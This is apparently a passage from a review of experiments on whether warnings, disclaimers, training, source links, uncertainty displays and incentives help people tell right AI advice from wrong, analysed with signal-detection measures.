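Warned participants rejected right advice at most two percentage points more often on the pictures with the reverse mix, a difference that could be chance. Over all 60 pictures, they made about 1.3 fewer mistakes in the first experiment (comparing the "20% wrong" warning with no information), 1.1 fewer in the second and 0.1 fewer in the third. They followed wrong advice less often and still accepted nearly all the right advice, which looks like better discrimination between right and wrong advice.

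The task cannot show that it was, because people can judge the pictures very well on their own. Someone who ignores every label will still disagree with most wrong ones and agree with most right ones. If we score the group that never had the AI as though they had seen the labels, they "rejected" 96% of the wrong ones and 3% of the right ones, a d′ of about 3.6. The warned group that did see the labels scored about 2.7.

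So the warnings may simply have persuaded some participants to ignore the AI. Ignoring it was a good choice in this task, since the group without it made about two mistakes in 60 and the assisted groups made nearly four. But the AI did help on pictures with the reverse mix, where people without it made more errors (13%) than people who saw its correct labels (3% to 5%). Vicente and Matute cannot fully explain this, because in their earlier studies people working alone had not struggled with those pictures.

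Vicente and Matute advise caution with warnings about bias. They cite a study by Gaba and colleagues (2024) in which people who saw such a warning were less likely to trust a fair model.

### General caution, error rates and known weaknesses

A general warning applies equally to all 60 labels, so it gives people no reason to doubt one more than another. A stated error rate is more useful, because a person can use it to work out how confident she must be to overrule the AI. Suppose she knows that the AI is wrong 20% of the time, and her errors are unrelated to its errors. When they disagree about a picture, she should keep her own answer only if she is more than 80% sure of it. If she is 75% sure, she should follow the AI, because its answer is more likely to be right.

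But the threshold is the same for every picture, and she must still work out how sure she is. The threshold can also be wrong. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) points out that real systems often have to give advice on data unlike any they have seen, and an error rate measured on familiar data may not hold there.

Describing where the AI fails lets people treat its labels in those cases differently from the rest. Suppose participants at Deusto had read that the AI is unreliable when the two colours are nearly balanced. Of the 60 pictures, 20 are nearly balanced, and the AI mislabels ten of them. It labels the other 40 correctly. By the break-even rule, rejecting advice on those 40 can only do harm. On the 20 nearly balanced pictures, the AI is right half the time, so rejecting more advice helps if people reject more wrong labels than right ones.

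The value of this information is clearest if the pictures are harder to judge than the real ones. For example, a person might judge only 70% of the balanced pictures correctly on her own, but get all of the others right.

| Policy | Expected right answers out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Follow every label | 50 |
| Use her own judgment on 20 pictures chosen at random | 51.3 |
| Use her own judgment on the 20 balanced pictures | 54 |

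She checks the same amount under the last two policies, but gains three times as much when she knows where to look. The Deusto AI would have been ideal for testing this in practice, since all its errors share a visible feature, but none of the warnings mentioned that feature.

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) calls such information "behavior descriptions". One example is a notice that a filter wrongly flags marketing emails as spam 53% of the time. Readers can apply this because they can tell whether an email is marketing. A notice that an AI struggles with "unusual cases" would help much less, since readers may not recognise an unusual case.

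Somebody also has to discover the AI's weaknesses before people can be taught about them. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) partly automates this step. Its algorithm searches past decisions for groups of similar cases in which people should have relied on the AI differently. A language model then describes each group in words, and new users learn the resulting rules in an introductory session. In tests on detecting objects and answering questions, this could make human-AI teams more accurate. The gain is consistent with people getting better at telling good AI advice from bad, but it could also come from people more often following an AI that was more accurate than they were.

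### Meeting the failures in training

Researchers studying cockpits and control rooms faced the same problem long before AI advice became common. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a flight simulator experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick with 80 student volunteers. Students with an automated aid responded far less reliably than those who used only the instruments. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of such research, concludes that automation bias (errors caused by relying too heavily on an automated aid) "cannot be prevented by training or instructions".

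That is too sweeping, judging by a small experiment in which some people saw the aid fail during training. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey asked 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the aid by clicking to open gauges and graphs.

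Bahner and colleagues told all the students that the aid might fail and warned them to cross-check it. For half of them, the aid then worked perfectly in training. For the rest, it missed two of ten faults, and the experimenters made sure they found out. In the main session, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth.

Eight of ten students who had only heard the warning overlooked this fault until the system was in an extremely critical state, compared with two of 11 who had met failures in training. The groups are tiny, but a difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p < .01). When the aid missed another fault later, two of nine warned students and two of 11 trained students overlooked it, apparently because the earlier miss had taught the warned students what the warning had not.

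For the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but gave a false diagnosis. About three quarters of the students ordered the wrong repair, and having met missed faults in training made no difference. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006), students who met false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look at the gauges more often while the aid raised no alarm. People seem to learn to distrust only the function that failed. Training would therefore have to include every important kind of failure, and designers may not know them all.

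The benefit in the 2008 experiment came at least partly from checking more often. While the aid reported no problem, students who had encountered faults it missed made about 19 checks a minute, compared with 14 for the others. Bahner and colleagues do not report how often either group raised the alarm when nothing was wrong, so d′ cannot be calculated. Checking was also not always enough, since one in five of the students who ordered the wrong repair had looked at everything they needed to prove the diagnosis false.

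In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of the output of a generative AI that draws diagrams, on either easier or harder tasks. The 577 participants used the AI less when they saw more errors, but errors on easier tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on harder ones. The drop in use shows that seeing errors made people more reluctant to use the AI, but not that they became better at choosing when to use it. Anthis and colleagues suggest studying error patterns that people can easily learn, which would better test this ability.

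Making people accountable for their decisions might also encourage them to check the advice. But Vicente and Matute suggest that accountability can lead people to follow advice against their own judgment, because they fear blame if they contradict the AI and turn out to be wrong. Participants in the Deusto experiments only imagined being clinicians and answered to nobody, so the experiments cannot show which effect is stronger.

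### Teaching people how AI fails

Lessons on how AI works and fails fall between a warning and direct experience. Chiang and Yin (2022) studied this kind of training for laypeople in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*. According to *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), Chiang and Yin had found in a 2021 experiment that a short text reduced over-reliance by cautioning people that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data. Puppart and Aru's own intervention did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations.

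Puppart and Aru had 36 Estonian high school students solve eight maths puzzles with recorded advice from ChatGPT, half of it wrong. Nineteen of the students, chosen at random, first spent about four minutes reading a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. The other 17 read only a general introduction.

Students who read the full text accepted 49% of the wrong advice, compared with 56% in the other group, but this difference was not significant. (The printed p of .236 is for a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test gives .47.) They also rejected 37% of the right advice, compared with 19%, and this difference was significant (p = .025). By these averages, the text made students more inclined to reject advice and lowered their d′ from about 0.7 to 0.4, although a drop that size could be chance in such a small study.

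Students who rejected wrong advice then chose among four other options, and were right in only 22 of 69 cases, little better than guessing. If that success rate was the same in both groups, the text lowered students' accuracy by about eight percentage points. Taking longer over the first decision did not help, because slower students accepted less right advice as well as less wrong advice.

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave pupils much more practice. In a two-hour workshop at a French middle school, pupils learned why language models make mistakes, then tried out prompts, judged the answers and revised the prompts where necessary. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended the workshop solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out important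 information.

Trained pupils accepted 52% of the incomplete prompts and 74% of the complete ones, while the other pupils accepted 67% and 79%. The d′ for telling the two kinds apart was 0.53 for trained pupils and 0.28 for the others, but this difference was not significant (p = .15). Clerc and colleagues report no difference in response bias, but they measured it with β, which stays close to 1 when d′ is low, however biased the person is. The other common index, c, works out at about −0.35 for trained pupils and −0.62 for the others, so trained pupils were less inclined to accept prompts of either kind.

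The clearer signs of better judgment came after the chatbot had answered. After accepting an incomplete prompt, trained pupils asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Trained pupils' ratings of whether an answer was correct also depended more on whether the prompt had been complete. This suggests they were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, but Clerc and colleagues did not collect the conversations, in order to protect pupils' privacy. They inferred the quality of an answer from the type of prompt, so they could not check whether a pupil had judged a particular answer correctly.

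The trained group also scored slightly higher on the science problems (11.4 out of 20 against 10.3, p = .04). Timetables decided which classes attended the workshop, so some of the difference may have existed beforehand. Clerc and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of the pupils' earlier ability in science.

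## Disclaimers, sources and incentives in chatbot studies

Most people who use chatbots have probably seen a disclaimer such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes." Like the Paderborn distrust instruction, this kind of disclaimer applies to every answer and doesn't indicate which ones are wrong. But it is much shorter and stays on the screen, whereas the Paderborn participants received their instruction once, before they started. Keeping a warning in view might make it more effective by reminding people of it when they decide, or less effective because people stop noticing text that is always there.

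In their review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish between the effects a warning might have on people's scepticism of an answer, whether they check it and whether they rely on it. A disclaimer directly affects only scepticism. People who doubt an answer may still not check it, or may check it and miss the error. In an experiment by Spearing and colleagues described in the review, countermeasures made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific AI-generated misinformation. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions in the review.

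### Disclaimers shown with the advice

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared a disclaimer with two other ways of making people more careful. The 400 online participants answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test, each with five options, and estimated from photographs how many beans were in two glass jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for accuracy. The researchers had prepared good and bad advice for each question and chose between them at random.

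A control group saw the advice unchanged. A second group saw it with a disclaimer encouraging them to verify it, and a third saw it with highlighting on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest. The fourth group received advice that implied an answer without stating it, so they had to work out the last step themselves.

These changes generally reduced over-reliance, but they also made people follow less of the useful advice. Implicit answers helped people stick to their own judgment when it was better than the AI's, but people took significantly longer to answer. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance and made people think worse of the advice. Only the disclaimer made reliance more appropriate overall, and it did so only on the logic questions.

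Perhaps a reminder to verify helps only when people have something to verify. A participant can reread a logic question and look for flaws in the AI's argument, but she can't count the beans in the middle of a jar. This is a guess, because the experiment had just two questions of each kind, and one success among six combinations of intervention and task could easily be chance. The two tasks also differ in how advice can be wrong. If a jar holds 403 chickpeas and a participant first guesses 150, advice of 250 is far too low but would still improve her answer. Bo and colleagues therefore judged the advice on beans by comparing it with each person's first estimate.

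On the logic questions, less over-reliance on the advice does not necessarily mean many more right answers, because people who rejected wrong advice still had four other options to choose from. Participants' confidence generally rose more when they chose wrongly between the advice and their own answer than when they chose correctly, so it was a poor guide to whether they had made the right choice.

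Bo and colleagues had reason to expect some effect from the disclaimer, because an earlier classroom study had found that a disclaimer reduced students' over-reliance on incorrect guidance from a language model. That result covers only incorrect guidance, so the students may have followed the chatbot less whether or not it was right.

Kıyak and colleagues tested the standard "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warning on medical students who used ChatGPT to reason about diagnoses. According to Blanchard and colleagues, students who saw the warning took ChatGPT's advice about as readily as students who did not. In principle, the warning could have made them reject more wrong advice and accept more right advice, leaving the total unchanged, but this seems unlikely for a four-word warning.

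In a 2024 experiment, Metzger and colleagues had people read a disclaimer about a chatbot's limitations beforehand. They found that this advance information about possible errors did not affect trust. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) nevertheless cites the experiment as evidence that such disclaimers can reduce excessive trust. Even a change in trust would not show how people treated right and wrong answers.

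### Can a disclaimer make people overconfident?

*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) argues that disclaimers can backfire because some people take "this may be inaccurate" as a sign that the system is honest and knows its limits, and so trust it more. That could well happen, but the study provides almost no evidence that it does.

The 52 participants read short paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI-generated information. Each paragraph had either no disclaimer or one in small print, in bold or in a banner at the top. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the paragraph, how likely it was to be correct and how much the disclaimer had influenced them. They made no decisions, and the study did not compare accurate paragraphs with inaccurate ones. It therefore can't measure overconfidence, which is confidence that exceeds accuracy.

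The disclaimer's position had no significant effect on how much influence people said it had. People rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 on average even when there was no disclaimer, compared with 3.23 to 3.40 when there was one, so the question can't have measured much. Todkar compares trust between domains, and between paragraphs with and without persuasive phrases, but doesn't test the claim by comparing trust with and without a disclaimer. The claim is based instead on open-ended comments, such as one from a participant who felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limitations.

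### A warning about a biased writing assistant

A disclaimer about mistakes may also fail to cover an AI that is one-sided rather than wrong. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, March 2026) had 2,582 participants in total, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Editing Changes Thinking Too... Warnings About Biased Writing Prove Ineffective*. They wrote about contested issues such as the death penalty, and some of them received autocomplete suggestions that favoured one side. Requarth (2026) reports in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* that warnings failed to protect people from the biased assistant.

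Science News Explores' *Sneaky* reports that participants' attitudes moved towards the AI's side by almost half a point on the rating scale, and that about three quarters of participants thought the AI's suggestions were balanced. Reading a warning similar to "ChatGPT can make mistakes" before writing did not protect participants from the shift, and telling other participants about the bias afterwards did not undo it. Scientific American reports that attitudes shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text.

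There is no correct opinion on the death penalty, so the suggestions can't be divided into right and wrong. The result shows that the warning did not reduce influence, but it does not show whether people could tell good advice from bad. People also had no clear moment at which to reject the AI's advice. Requarth points out that noticing a wrong suggestion is different from noticing that one's sense of the whole problem has shifted. Someone watching for factual mistakes may find none in a one-sided paragraph.

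Another experiment suggests that an advance warning can reduce an AI's influence when it gives people a specific reason for suspicion. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic policy with ChatGPT over three rounds. Each participant disagreed with the consensus among economists on the assigned policy, and the researchers told ChatGPT to argue truthfully for that consensus. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources close to the party they opposed. One version of this warning included a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. Believing that the model was biased made people harder to persuade.

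If the economists' consensus is correct, this warning reduced reliance on correct advice, so more people kept a misconception. In the writing study, a similar drop in the AI's influence would have looked like protection. The model never argued for a mistaken position, so the experiment can't show whether the warning would also have protected people from wrong advice.

### Do repeated notices work better than advance ones?

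One explanation for the mixed results is that notices work when they stay in view and fail when people read them only beforehand. The classroom study and Metzger and colleagues' null result fit this explanation, but several other results do not.

| Warning | When people saw it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer in a classroom | During use | Less reliance on wrong guidance |
| Bo and colleagues, logic questions | With the advice | More appropriate reliance |
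| Bo and colleagues, beans in a jar | With the advice | No improvement in appropriate reliance |
| "ChatGPT can make mistakes", medical students | Presumably during use | No change in advice-taking |
| Metzger and colleagues | Beforehand | No change in trust |
| Distrust instruction in Paderborn | Beforehand | Almost no change in reliance |
| Biased writing assistant | Beforehand | No protection |
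| Political bias of ChatGPT | Beforehand | Less persuasion |
| Warnings about AI error in Deusto | Beforehand | Less wrong advice accepted |

The two results from Bo and colleagues are the most informative. The same people saw a disclaimer at the same point in both tasks, but it improved reliance in only one, so timing can't explain the difference. The last two rows show that advance warnings sometimes change behaviour.

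Requarth also describes a 1997 experiment by Fogg and Nass in which participants played a guessing game with a computer that praised them. The researchers repeatedly told some participants that the praise had nothing to do with how well they played, but these participants still rated their own performance and the computer's competence higher than people who received neutral feedback did. This is only indirect evidence about disclaimers, because feeling flattered is not the same as following advice.

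What a warning says and whether people can check the advice may matter more than when the warning appears. The political warning gave people a motive to resist, and participants in Deusto could see the right answer by looking at the colours. But the studies differ in so many ways that almost any explanation would fit some of them. A proper test would use one task and one wording, and randomly assign people to see the warning beforehand, throughout or not at all.

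Such a test would also need to last long enough for people to get used to the notice. Participants in Bo and colleagues' study answered only four questions, while a regular user may see the same notice thousands of times. Short experiments may therefore overestimate the effect of a standing notice. But most participants already know that chatbots make mistakes, so a new notice adds little. In Villavicencio and colleagues' study, many participants who were given no extra cue said they checked the answers because they knew AI was not fully accurate.

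### Sources and visible contradictions

Unlike a disclaimer, links to sources make an answer easier to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested such links with 308 people, who each answered eight two-option questions with the help of "Theta", a fictitious chatbot. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

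The first two columns of the table give the share of Theta's answers that people accepted. The other columns are calculated from these two, including d′, which measures how well people told wrong advice from right.

| Theta's answer came with | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | −0.17 |
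| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 0.15 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 0.10 |

Without explanations or sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, which gives a negative d′. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The wrong answers therefore tended to sound more plausible than the right ones.

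Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources alone raised acceptance of right answers by six points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by ten. A change like this raises accuracy no matter how often the AI is right, so the break-even rule doesn't limit its use.

Adding sources helped less when the answer also had an explanation, lowering acceptance of wrong answers by six points and raising acceptance of right ones by two. Chatbots usually explain their answers, so these smaller changes probably better reflect everyday use.

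Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37% of the time if they clicked on a source, compared with 24% if sources were available but they did not click. Part of this gap may arise because careful people click more. Those who clicked also spent about twice as long on each question.

Kim and colleagues had also checked that the sources were real and relevant, and found they tended to be accurate, so a reader who followed a link from a wrong answer had a good chance of finding the right one. But chatbots also cite pages that don't exist or don't support their claims. Some participants reported taking the mere presence of links as a sign of quality. If people do this, bad sources could make them accept more wrong answers.

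Contradictions within an explanation can reveal an error without any outside source. For example, Theta's wrong answer about Brazil gave the country 213 million of the continent's 430 million people, about half. The errors were fairly easy to see, yet people accepted 70% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83% of those with a consistent one. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so something else about those three questions could explain the difference. None of the right answers contained a contradiction, so nobody knows how much right advice people would reject because of a harmless slip.

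Asking the chatbot to check itself did not help much in an earlier part of the study. Sixteen people answered questions with ChatGPT, then tried the same questions again with follow-up prompts, such as a request to explain why its answer might be wrong. They changed their final answer in only three of 47 cases, each time from wrong to right. In two of those cases, ChatGPT's answer had also changed from wrong to right.

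### Uncertainty in finer detail

Another way to direct people's attention is to show where the AI is unsure. Villavicencio and colleagues divided 192 people into four groups and gave them all the same answers to eight difficult medical questions. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step in the reasoning, a third saw uncertain words shaded red, and the last saw no uncertainty information. Everyone could open links and search the web.

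| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% |
| Each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% |

None of the three displays improved accuracy or significantly changed how much more often people accepted right answers than wrong ones, even when the display gave more detail. Shading individual words raised acceptance of right and wrong answers by about six points each, though the paper's table of results, which gives slightly different averages, shows an 11-point rise for wrong answers.

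Showing uncertainty scores for each reasoning step didn't change how often people accepted the AI's answers, but it made them check less. People who saw the scores opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. They also became less confident in their own answers. Measuring only acceptance would have missed the drop in checking, and measuring only confidence might have suggested that people had become more careful.

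The cues may have been too poor to help. A language model's uncertainty about a word measures how likely it was to choose that word, not how likely the claim is to be true. The researchers note that models often remain overconfident when they are wrong, and they did not select answers based on how good the uncertainty scores were. They also balanced the questions by how uncertain the AI was and whether it was right. If that means uncertain answers were about as common among the right ones as among the wrong ones, even a person who followed the scores perfectly would have gained nothing. The experiment is therefore a realistic test of current displays, but it does not show what people could do with accurate ones.

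### Incentives and feedback

Sources don't help people who see no reason to open them. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested whether money and feedback give people a reason. Across three experiments, 1,372 participants worked on puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. Some could consult a chatbot, and hidden prompts determined whether it gave right or wrong answers. Those who could consult it did so on more than half of the questions.

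Compared with working without the chatbot, participants in the first experiment were 25 percentage points more accurate when the chatbot was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. The researchers call this pattern the signature of "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* reports that participants accepted wrong answers 80% of the time.

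Someone who examines every answer but can't find the errors will also do better when the AI is right and worse when it is wrong, so this pattern alone doesn't show that people failed to think. Nor does it show that using the chatbot was a mistake. If these gains and losses stayed the same, access to the chatbot would raise average accuracy whenever it was right more than 37.5% of the time (25 × 0.375 = 15 × 0.625). The clearer sign of a problem is that using the chatbot made people more confident even when it had led them into an error.

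In the third experiment, participants could earn money for each correct answer and learned after each question whether they had been right. This improved their performance, most of all when the chatbot was right. When it was wrong, they still did worse than people without a chatbot. Shaw and Nave conclude that incentives and feedback may partly reduce surrender but do not remove it. Unlike a typical warning, they improved performance without making people less likely to follow correct advice.

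The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it can't show which of the two helped. Payment gives people a reason to try on every puzzle, whether or not they consult the AI. Feedback shows them that a confident answer was wrong, while a disclaimer only says that it might be. In practice, an employer can reward accuracy, but someone who asks a chatbot about a contract or a symptom may not learn for months, if ever, whether the answer was right.
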